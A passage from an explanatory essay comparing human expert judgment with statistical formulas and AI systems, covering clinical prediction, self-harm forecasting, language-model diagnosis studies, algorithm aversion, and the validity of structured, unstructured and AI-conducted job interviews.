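Here Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum reproduces the clinician's judgments. G is how closely those two sums agree. C measures any insight the clinician has that a weighted sum leaves out, such as a meaningful pattern among several scores. The first product, about 0.07, is what the copy gains by being consistent. The second, about 0.05, is what it loses by leaving out the insight. The psychologists did have insight that their copies lacked, but it helped them slightly less than their inconsistency hurt them.

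Averaging also removes noise. The mean judgment of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, better than the typical copy, and a copy of the mean did no better. But few hospitals can ask 29 psychologists about every patient. A much simpler formula, which added three of the scores and subtracted two others, reached 0.44. The best individual psychologist reached 0.39.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the choice of weights in a formula hardly matters. To build an equal-weight formula, someone picks relevant facts, puts them on a common scale, decides whether each counts for or against, and adds them up. Dawes also tried random weights with the correct sign. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome in five sets of judgments.

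| What was predicted | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, by other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
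| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The five rows are not independent defeats for experts, because the second and third concern the same students and the judges in both were also students. The committee's figure rests on only 23 people. Goldberg's 29 psychologists are the best test of professional skill, and 5 of them beat the equal-weight formula.

Equal weights work because different weights produce very similar rankings, as long as every fact counts in the right direction. If X and Y are unrelated facts, a formula that counts Y double (X + 2Y) correlates at 0.80 with one that counts X double (2X + Y). Most of the accuracy comes from choosing the right facts and applying them the same way each time. Careful weights can still help when there is enough data to estimate them, and Grove and Meehl report that weighted formulas did best in their collection.

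Dawes thought that people are good at spotting which facts matter and bad at combining facts of different kinds. An admissions officer may know that grades and test scores both count, but not how far a strong result in one should make up for a weak result in the other. Vivid examples also distract people. Someone who remembers a student with modest scores and a brilliant career will give that student more weight than a table of results for hundreds of others.

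The clearest example is a study by Hillel Einhorn that Dawes describes. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They recorded the features they saw and rated the overall severity. Their ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

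### Two hard forecasts

In a study by Hannan and colleagues (2005), *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, therapists failed to identify 39 of the 40 clients who ended up worse, although therapists often say that they know when a client is getting worse. Hannan and colleagues told the therapists that about 8% of clients usually deteriorate, then asked them to predict the outcome for 550 clients. The therapists predicted that three would end up worse, and only one of the three did.

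The therapists were right about 509 of the 550 clients, or 93%, but they would have been right about 510 if they had predicted that nobody would get worse. A rule that compared clients' answers on a regular questionnaire with their expected progress flagged 85% of the deteriorating clients by the third session. It flagged all of them by the end of treatment, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers defined getting worse by scores on the same questionnaire. The rule also had information that therapists don't get from conversation alone. Hannan's result therefore supports asking clients directly and tracking their answers more than it shows that a formula beats an expert.

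The therapists might still have noticed deterioration once it happened, even if they failed to predict it. Hatfield and colleagues checked this in *Do we know when our clients get worse* (2010) by reading therapists' notes. The notes suggested that the therapist had noticed in 13 of the 41 cases in which clients had deteriorated. Some therapists may have noticed without writing it down, but a colleague who relied on the notes would have missed most of the cases.

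Suicide and self-harm are harder to predict, for machines as well as people. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford et al., 2019) pooled eight studies of 22,499 patients whom clinicians had classified without a scale. The clinicians identified 31% of the patients who went on to harm themselves. Of the patients they called high risk, 22% later harmed themselves.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025), a review and meta-analysis, found that algorithms gave a low-risk classification to more than half of the people who later died by suicide or came to hospital for self-harm. The algorithms did no better than traditional risk scales. Most of the studies reviewed were of poor or uncertain quality.

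Because suicide is rare, even a fairly good tool would mostly flag people who will not die by it. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 patients will die by suicide, and that a tool flags half of them along with 10% of everyone else. It will flag 1,020 people, of whom 25, or about 2.5%, will die by suicide. A hospital that helped only the people flagged would miss half of the deaths and spend most of its effort on patients who would not have died this way. Woodford and colleagues concluded that hospitals should allocate care by what patients need instead of by predicted risk. Under that approach, it matters less whether a person or a machine makes the prediction.

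In a smaller study, *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024), therapists predicted which of their patients would stop injuring themselves. They were right 63% of the time and an algorithm was right 67% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did better than predicting that every patient would stop, which was right 49% of the time. Adding the therapists' predictions to the algorithm did not make it more accurate. The therapists were no more likely to be right when they felt sure.

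*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies with a total of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy, which is too weak to settle a disagreement by asking who feels more certain.

### When intuition earns trust

Some experts do have remarkable intuition. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment and admired Meehl. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two largely agreed, and they set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

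Chess meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The rules never change, similar positions recur, and players usually suffer for a bad move within the same game. Players do acquire real intuition. Dawes cites research showing that a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to look at. Yet computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s. An expert's intuition can therefore deserve trust even when something else would do better.

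Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Wars and revolutions have few close precedents, and a forecaster may wait ten years to learn the result. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming current trends would continue.

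Even where experts do poorly, there may be no good formula to replace them. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, call geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" because the data are hard to quantify and nobody can agree which past cases resemble the present one. People still do most of this forecasting, and algorithms average and adjust their estimates. Mellers and colleagues think people should keep that role, though they expect hybrid methods to make the forecasts much more accurate.

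In most professional work, feedback is less clear and immediate than in chess but more so than in geopolitics. An anesthesiologist who gives too much of a drug sees the patient's blood pressure drop within minutes. A therapist whose client stops coming may never learn whether the client recovered or gave up. This difference in feedback could explain much of Hannan's result even if therapists are observant. A judge who decides that a defendant is sorry is in a worse position than the therapist, because the cues are faint and the judge seldom finds out what the defendant really felt.

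Family doctors assessing feverish children are a more favorable case for intuition, because they see many such children and most illnesses become clear within days. *Clinicians' Gut Feeling About Serious Infections in Children* (Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2012) followed 3,890 children and teenagers who saw a doctor in Flanders. The doctors recorded their assessment of each child and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. They judged that 3,369 did not have a severe illness, but six of these later went to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had recorded a gut feeling for two of the six and for 44 of the others.

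Those numbers make the feeling a strong signal. It was about 25 times as common among the children who turned out to be seriously ill:

$$\frac{2/6}{44/3363} \approx 25$$

Even so, only 2 of the 46 children who provoked the feeling had a serious infection, because such infections are rare. Four of the six children with serious infections did not provoke it. A doctor would be wise to respond to the feeling by looking again or seeing the child the next day, but not to be reassured by its absence. With only six serious cases, the true figure could be much higher or lower than 25.

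Family doctors' gut feelings about cancer also seem to carry information. In *GPs' Use of Gut Feelings When Assessing Cancer Risk*, Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020) pooled the available studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times as high when the doctor had recorded such a feeling.

Van den Bruel and colleagues found that doctors' gut feelings about children were associated with drowsiness, a child who did not laugh, abnormal breathing, convulsions and weight loss. The strongest association was with a parent's worry that this illness was different from earlier ones. Doctors could record most of these, so a rule might eventually use them. For now, gut feeling lets doctors catch some children whom the formal assessment misses, which is about the best evidence there is for the skill Chida appeals to.

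### The broken leg

Clinicians often reply to Meehl that statistics describe groups, whereas clinicians treat a unique person. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a doctor who recommends a risky operation and, when asked how often it kills people, answers that the patient is an individual and not a statistic. Few patients would accept this answer. Grove and Meehl concede that a real problem remains, because every person belongs to many groups, such as people of the same age or with the same diagnosis, and each group may give a different probability.

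Sometimes, though, a person knows a decisive fact that a formula leaves out. Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula gives a probability of 0.90 that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. It omits broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but everyone understands that a broken leg is likely to keep someone at home.

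Meehl's broken-leg example is deliberately easy, because the injury is certain and its effect on the outcome is close to certain. A parole officer who overrides a risk score because a prisoner "seems different this time" can be sure of neither the change nor its effect. If clinicians treat every hunch as a broken leg, they will lose the benefit of the formula.

A clinician who overrides a formula's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden predictions were wrong. This is hard to achieve when the formula is usually right. Suppose its predictions are correct for 700 of 1,000 people. If the clinician reverses 100 of them at random, about 70 correct predictions become wrong and 30 wrong ones become correct, so the number of correct predictions falls to about 660.

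People seem to override statistical rules too often. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009), in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, found three studies in which evaluators could adjust a statistical risk score using their own judgment, and in all three the adjusted scores predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found the same in Ontario, where staff used overrides mostly to move people into higher risk categories. These studies all come from one field, however. Officials in it have a reason to be cautious, because the public will blame them for a released prisoner who reoffends but not for one they held too long, so they might knowingly accept some loss of accuracy.

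The studies don't show that every override was a mistake. A few may have been based on real "broken legs", decisive facts that the rule left out, and been outnumbered by overrides based on bad hunches. An organization could try to keep the good overrides by asking staff to name the fact behind each one and then checking how those cases turned out.

### Diagnosis, examination and care

Meehl's comparisons begin after the information has been collected. A doctor also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, judge what a lump feels like, and then look after the patient. The 136 studies included some on diagnosis, but they provide little evidence about these other tasks.

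Even on diagnosis alone, simple rules have a mixed record. In the few studies that compare doctors with a scoring rule for a particular disease, the rule is rarely better outright. Usually one misses fewer cases and the other raises fewer false alarms, because they use different thresholds for diagnosing the disease. Which is better depends on whether missing the disease is worse than treating a healthy person.

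Unlike a short formula applied to a fixed list of facts, a large language model can choose which question to ask next. Dawes believed that formulas could never replace experts in deciding what to look for. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues (2025) tested roughly that ability. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that began with a short description of the patient. The doctor or AI system then asked questions and ordered tests, and a program with access to the full case supplied the answers.

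The 21 doctors who took part correctly diagnosed about 20% of the cases they attempted. A Microsoft system running on OpenAI's o3 model correctly diagnosed about 80% and spent less on tests. The doctors were generalists working without colleagues, reference books or internet searches, and the journal tends to publish cases that would puzzle almost anyone. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the idea that only a person can decide what to investigate. It is weaker evidence about ordinary patients, for whom the best next step may be to order no tests.

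Part of *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2025) used the records of fewer than 80 ordinary patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors each read the same text and gave their diagnoses, and other doctors graded these without knowing the source. At the first stage, when a nurse had just assessed the patient and information was scarcest, the model was exactly or very nearly right in about two-thirds of the cases and the two doctors in about half. The gap shrank as more results came in.

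This is the closest modern test of Meehl's question, since both sides had the same information. It also has the same limits as the earlier contests. The doctors who competed with the model never met the patients, and much of the model's input came from staff who had met them.

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) tested AMIE, a Google language model that had to gather its own information by questioning patients. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or one of 20 family doctors by typed chat. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists who read the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy. However, typed chat suits a language model and is unfamiliar to most doctors, and the doctors in the study could not see or touch the patient. The study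 shows that a machine can take a good history from a cooperative actor who knows the script.

Real patients give a model less useful information than a written case does. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Three language models given the full text of the scenarios named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who described the same scenarios to the same models in their own words named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever method they liked at home. Users left out important details and sometimes ignored or misread good advice.

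A doctor might have done better at getting the story from them, but the study had no group of doctors for comparison. All of these studies used models older than the best ones available by late 2026, so the gap in reasoning has probably moved further in AI's favor. None of them tested a physical examination. A system that reads text cannot know that an abdomen is tender or that a child has stopped laughing unless someone describes it.

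This evidence weakens only parts of Chida's claim. Working out a diagnosis from a written record is no longer a good example of what only doctors can do, and choosing tests and questions looks like a weaker example than it did a few years ago. But Chida's supervisor noticed that a patient was frightened and talked with her, which a comparison of diagnoses doesn't measure.

### Algorithm aversion

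Professionals have known about Meehl's findings for decades but mostly haven't changed their practice. Dawes gives the example of a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which tried the simple MMPI formula and then dropped it because it made obvious errors, although no one had found a clinician who made fewer errors.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion*. In one experiment, participants used application data to predict how well business students would do, and could earn money for accuracy. They had to choose between their own predictions and a statistical model's. Those who had first seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. People seemed to forgive a human error more readily than the same error, or a smaller one, from an algorithm.

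An error can be good evidence against an algorithm if nobody knows how often it fails. But the participants were wrong to give up the algorithm after seeing that it was the better forecaster. Perhaps they thought a person could learn from an error and an algorithm could not, or they hoped that their own next guess would be perfect.

Later research shows that the aversion is neither universal nor fixed. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. This made people much more willing to use the model, and how much they could adjust the forecasts hardly mattered. An employer or hospital could therefore allow small adjustments without losing much accuracy.

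Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The tasks included estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph and the popularity of a song. Participants had usually not seen the algorithm make a mistake, which may explain much of the difference from Dietvorst's finding of algorithm aversion. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced national security forecasters gave little weight to advice from either source, which reduced their accuracy.

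## Hiring by interview

A job interview calls on both abilities discussed so far. The interviewer has to read a person in conversation and then combine the impressions into a prediction of how well that person will work. Employers have an advantage over judges because they can see how the people they hire turn out. Psychologists have used records of job performance for decades to measure how well interviews predict it.

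The result depends heavily on the kind of interview. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer decides what to ask each applicant and how to weigh the answers. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores the answers on the same scale.

### How well interviews predict performance

For over 20 years, the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who put the validity of structured interviews at 0.51 and of unstructured ones at 0.38. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered these to 0.42 and 0.19. Structured interviews still ranked above every other method examined, including tests of job knowledge (0.40) and cognitive ability (0.31). Unstructured interviews ranked near the bottom, though above years of job experience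 (0.07).

With a validity of 0.3, as calculated earlier, the better of two randomly chosen applicants scores higher about 60% of the time. For any validity r, under the same bell-curve assumption, the probability is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

The table applies the formula to the old and new estimates.

| Kind of interview | Validity, Schmidt and Hunter | Better applicant scores higher | Validity, Sackett and colleagues | Better applicant scores higher |
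|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.51 | 67% | 0.42 | 64% |
| Unstructured | 0.38 | 62% | 0.19 | 56% |

An unstructured interview therefore ranks 56 in 100 pairs of applicants correctly, compared with 50 for a coin toss. The benefit is larger when an employer picks the best of many. Under the same assumptions, the top scorer among ten applicants will on average perform at the level of the 61st percentile of applicants after unstructured interviews and the 74th after structured ones. If interviews predicted performance perfectly, the top scorer would on average perform at the level of the 94th percentile.

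### Why the estimates fell

A company can compare interview scores with job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired those who interviewed well, their scores will all be fairly high, and the correlation between scores and performance will look weaker than it would among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. Suppose that the correlation is 0.42 among all applicants and that a company hires the top half on interview score alone. Among the people hired, the correlation will be about 0.27.

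Researchers can correct for this if they know U, the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among the people hired:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{U\,r}{\sqrt{1 + (U^2 - 1)\,r^2}}$$

The meta-analysis behind Schmidt and Hunter's figures used a U of 1.47, which raised the figure for structured interviews from 0.37 to 0.51 and the figure for unstructured ones from 0.27 to 0.38. But it had values of U for only 14 of its 245 studies and applied their average to all of them.

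Sackett and colleagues objected that those 14 studies were probably not typical. Calculating U requires the scores of everyone who applied, so the researchers in those studies must have interviewed applicants. In most validity studies, researchers instead interview people who already work for the company and compare their scores with their current performance. The company hired these employees by some other method, so their scores will vary less than applicants' scores only to the extent that the two methods favor the same people. Sackett and colleagues calculated that this usually narrows the spread by less than 10%. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that about 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses they reviewed used current employees.

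Removing the correction lowers the figure for unstructured interviews from 0.38 to 0.27, which is only part of the fall. The rest came from adding a newer and larger meta-analysis, in which unstructured interviews did worse. Schmidt and Hunter's figure for them was based on nine studies with 531 people. For structured interviews, the newer data raised the figure from 0.37 to 0.42, partly offsetting the removal of the correction.

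Sackett and colleagues kept a second correction, for errors in measuring performance. Most studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, but two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this disagreement weakens any correlation with the ratings. Without either correction, the average correlations were 0.32 for structured interviews and 0.13 for unstructured ones.

Some specialists think Sackett and colleagues went too far. In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) argued that a lack of information about range restriction doesn't mean there was no restriction. They cited older research in which studies of applicants and studies of current employees produced about the same correlations, which suggests that range restriction affects both to a similar degree. They would rather estimate the spread among applicants from national data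 on job seekers, adjusted downward, than assume that hiring had left it unchanged.

In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett's side answered a related article by Oh and other colleagues. They favored correcting for range restriction whenever the necessary information exists, but said that studies of current employees seldom report how the company chose them. They argued that leaving out the correction in such studies would make validity look only modestly lower than it is. They accepted that range restriction could be severe in the situations Oh described, but thought those situations were uncommon.

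The dispute matters less for the choice between the two kinds of interview. Even if Oh's side is entirely right and the full old correction should be applied to the new figures, validity would be about 0.56 for structured interviews and 0.27 for unstructured ones, and the unstructured interview would still rank only 59% of pairs correctly.

Averages also hide a lot of variation between employers. Sackett and colleagues estimate that structured interviews have a validity of at least 0.18 in nine settings out of ten. For unstructured interviews the figure is −0.01, so in about one setting in ten they are useless or slightly worse. A recruiter who claims to be better than average may be right, but only records of how interviewees later performed could show it.

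### A bad procedure

In a structured interview, a person still asks the questions and scores the answers, and on average this method predicts performance better than any test Sackett and colleagues examined. The evidence therefore counts against unstructured interviews rather than human judgment in general. The averages for the two kinds of interview come largely from different employers and jobs, so structure may not explain the whole gap. But the pattern fits the earlier evidence on clinical judgment, where people were useful observers and became less accurate when they combined their observations without a fixed rule.

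This makes the objection from human ability harder to state. Warnock describes hearing something in a candidate's voice, and structured interviews are meant to keep that sort of impression from dominating. If people judge applicants best when they follow a script and a scoring scale, their success doesn't come from the feel for people that the objection relies on. A script and a scoring scale are also much easier to automate than a feel for people.

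Employers can also combine interviews with other methods. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every combination of five common methods, including structured interviews and cognitive tests. The average was 0.47 with their revised figures, only slightly below the 0.51 from the older ones.

### Why interviewers feel sure

*Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) examines why interviewers don't notice how little unstructured interviews predict. Students predicted the semester grades of two fellow students. They had useful background information on both, including previous grades, and also interviewed one of them. Their predictions were less accurate for the student they had interviewed.

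The researchers call this dilution. Someone who relies on previous grades can predict future grades fairly well. An interview adds many impressions that have little to do with grades, and the interviewer gives those impressions some of the weight that previous grades deserve.

In some of the interviews, the answers were effectively random. The interviewer could ask only questions with two possible answers, and the student being interviewed secretly chose between them by a rule based on the first letters of the question's last two words, so the answers revealed nothing about the student. None of the interviewers reported noticing, and they felt they had got to know the student at least as well as interviewers who received honest answers did. People are good at making a coherent story out of whatever they hear, and they seem to take the coherence as a sign that the story is true. In a further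 study, participants who knew how the random interviews worked still preferred one to no interview at all.

These were students predicting grades, a task for which they had unusually good background information. A manager who has only a candidate's thin resume has less accuracy to lose by adding an interview. But Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid (2016), in *Overconfidence in Personnel Selection*, found a similar problem among people who make hiring decisions for a living. Those who saw unstructured interview results along with test scores were more overconfident than those who saw only the test scores.

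Experience does little to correct this, because interviewers rarely learn how the people they turned down would have done. Suppose 80% of applicants would do the job well. An interviewer who chose among them at random would see four out of five hires succeed, and could easily credit this to good judgment. Warnock says her knowledge comes from watching placements succeed and fail, but a recruiter can watch only the people who were placed.

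A medical school once found out by accident how applicants it had rejected would perform. In 1979, the University of Texas Medical School at Houston had already chosen its class of 150 when the state legislature told it to admit 50 more. The school went back to applicants it had rejected after interviews. The more sought-after ones already had places elsewhere, so it had to take people from near the bottom of its ranking. *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students* (DeVaul et al., 1987) followed both groups through medical school and a year of further training, and found no meaningful difference in dropout rates, academic results or clinical performance.

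The interviewers' preferences had predicted almost nothing about how the students would do. However, the school had interviewed only applicants with good academic records, so probably nearly all of them were capable of becoming doctors. With only 50 students in the second group, the study could also have missed a small advantage for the first. The result is stronger evidence that the interviews couldn't distinguish among good applicants than that they couldn't have identified hopeless ones.

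### AI as the interviewer

The largest test of AI in this role is a field experiment that the economists Jabarian and Henkel report in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that was hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned each of the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned without a choice, 40,103 to the AI and 13,557 to people.

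The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It worked from the same guide as the human recruiters, with up to 14 topics and room for follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardized test of language and analytical skills. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and made the hiring decision. The experiment therefore tested only whether AI can conduct an interview.

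| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed a month after starting | 46 | 54 |

In relative terms, applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be working there a month later. Each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

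More of the applicants interviewed by AI were still employed after a month because more of them got offers and started work. Among those who started, about 82% lasted a month, whichever kind of interviewer they had. That is still a good result for the employer. If recruiters had been too lenient toward applicants interviewed by AI, the extra people they hired should have left sooner, and there was no sign of this. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report "no decline in the productivity of hired workers."

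Few recruiters predicted these results. The company surveyed 173 of them after the experiment, before they knew the outcome. Only 15% expected AI interviews to lead to more offers, only 13% expected better retention, and 61% expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality. Yet 133 of these recruiters had already reviewed interviews conducted by AI, and recruiters in the experiment on average scored such interviews higher than their own interviews.

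The AI seems to have done better because it followed the guide more consistently. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of those led by people. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that slight differences in how recruiters conduct interviews add noise to the information the company collects, and that AI reduces this noise.

Its applicants also spoke in ways that recruiters tended to reward, with more back-and-forth and fewer questions of their own. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, points out that in a fluent conversation applicants can benefit from a style of speaking that has nothing to do with the job. That risk is smaller than usual here, because customer service consists largely of talking to people.

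Applicants didn't seem to mind the AI much. Given the choice, 78% picked it, perhaps mainly because it was available at any hour. Those who picked it had somewhat lower test scores than those who asked for a person. The AI's interviews felt less natural, 5% of its applicants refused to continue, and technical faults ended another 7% of its interviews. Recruiters also took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. Among remote applicants who were hired, the process took a median of 22 days with an AI interviewer and 19 with a person.

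A month is a short time to judge a hire, even in an industry where up to 60% of American call center workers leave each year. The experiment doesn't show whether these employees will be any good after several years, or whether AI could interview equally well for a job that is harder to define. Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles, according to *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from his business school, Chicago Booth. After the study ended, he accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment company.

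The evidence on bias is weaker. In a survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by AI said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by people. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and it could not measure whether applicants had an equal chance of an offer.

### AI interviews for technical jobs

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested a different use of AI, in which it interviewed applicants whom recruiters would otherwise have judged from their resumes. The paper reports two experiments at micro1, an online recruitment company with which two of the paper's four authors are affiliated. Applicants for software jobs spent 30 to 40 minutes answering an AI's questions and doing a short coding task. The AI then rated their skills in a report for the recruiter.

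In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. Some recruiters chose a shortlist from resumes and an automated resume score, while others also had the AI's report. Hiring managers who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed the shortlisted applicants. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. The standard error was 8.5 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 points.

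The second experiment involved 34,493 applicants for a single junior programming job. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, and 19 passed the final interview in the AI group compared with 12 in the other. The gain of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 11.8, so the result is compatible with no gain. The AI group also had almost three times as many applicants, which by one of Aka and colleagues' estimates could alone account for 4.5 of the 20 points.

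The reports probably helped by exposing exaggerated resumes. In the second experiment, 21% of applicants who completed the AI interview listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent developer who checked a sample of 60 interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's ratings on this point.

Neither experiment compared the AI with a human interviewer, so much of the benefit might have come from giving applicants any structured interview at that stage. Nobody had done this before because having people interview thousands of applicants would have cost too much, which is a good reason to use AI but is little evidence of its skill. A more serious weakness is that the measure of success was another interview. Hiring managers may have passed the right people, but Aka and colleagues had no data on how anyone performed in the job.

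About 75% of the applicants the company invited to an AI interview never completed it. In the second experiment, these people were less likely than the others to report a new job on LinkedIn five months later (16% compared with 22%). Perhaps many of them weren't looking very hard for a job. Losing such applicants may not hurt the employer, but some of those who gave up could have been good at the job.

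*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing human and AI judgment directly. The researchers advertised programming, web design and content jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They asked many applicants to record answers to set questions, with no interviewer present. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 interviews by the same criteria.

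The recruiters could watch or listen to the recordings, while the AI had only a transcript. If voices and faces carried much useful information, the recruiters should have had an advantage. Yet the AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of whether applicants had a new job a year later and how senior it was. The AI had learned from more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts, so much of its skill came from people.

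Avery and colleagues traced some of the difference to familiar human weaknesses. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day. A good or bad first answer influenced how they scored later ones, and they tended to give similar ratings, which made it harder to tell applicants apart. The AI showed less of each problem.

The study counted people as successful if they were hired or promoted, usually by another employer who may well have relied on interviews too, so its results don't show who worked well. The AI also gave women and members of underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, and the share of women on a shortlist based on its scores would have been over 10 percentage points higher. The recruiters may have been biased against these applicants, or the AI may have been biased in their favor. Finding out would require comparing how equally rated men and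 women later performed, and LinkedIn profiles don't contain that information.

The recorded interviews put off many applicants. When Avery and colleagues asked applicants only to confirm that they were still interested, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live video interview with a person, 68% took part, but only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. Well-qualified people dropped out too. Among the 10% of applicants with the most experience, 36% completed the recorded interview, while 89% of similar applicants confirmed their interest when no interview was required.

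Most of this loss came from the recorded format, since telling applicants that an AI would score their answers made little further difference. In a follow-up experiment, people thought a recorded interview was less fair than a live one and assumed they would face more competition. These results give some support to Warnock's complaint that strong candidates drop out. An employer could end up choosing more accurately from a smaller and weaker group of applicants.

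## What weak human performance does and does not show about AI

The second step of the objection from human ability is that people have the ability to a useful degree. This step fails where people do as poorly as they do at detecting lies or conducting unstructured interviews. The third step, that AI lacks the ability too, may still be true, so poor human performance is not in itself a reason to use AI. For example, neither people nor computers can predict a fair coin toss.

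Evidence of human weakness removes one argument for keeping a person in charge, but it is not an argument for using AI. That argument has to come from tests of AI itself, which have gone fairly well for AI interviewers and mostly badly for general-purpose models used to detect lies.

### Four responses to a weak ability

An organization that finds its staff are bad at a task can respond in at least four ways, only one of which requires AI.

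Weak human performance on a task can be a reason to let AI do it. New York law required judges to decide bail solely on whether the defendant was likely to flee. In a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, a statistical model with the same information as the judges predicted flight better than they did. The researchers estimated that using the model could cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) discuss the study and point out that few important legal disputes depend on one measurable quantity. Even for bail, most states require judges to weigh several factors.

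It can also give people a better procedure. Structured interviews are one example, and training police to hold back evidence is another.

A third possibility is to stop using the cue but still make the judgment. For example, a judge who follows Lord Justice Leggatt's advice about demeanor still decides whether to believe the witness.

Finally, the organization can stop making that kind of judgment. A hospital that allocates care by need, as Woodford and colleagues proposed, no longer has to guess which patients will harm themselves.

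The right response depends on why people do badly. The doctors in Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease had useful information but used it badly, so a formula could help. In lie detection, the known cues are faint. Software may pick up signals that people cannot perceive, but its developers have to show that it does. When a whole profession fails at a task, the available information may be too poor for any person or system to succeed.

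### Reading faces by machine

Some companies sell software that infers emotions from faces. It could track every facial movement perfectly and still fail, because the movements may be weak evidence of what the person feels. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, concluded that people often don't scowl when they are angry, and that they make similar faces when they feel other things.

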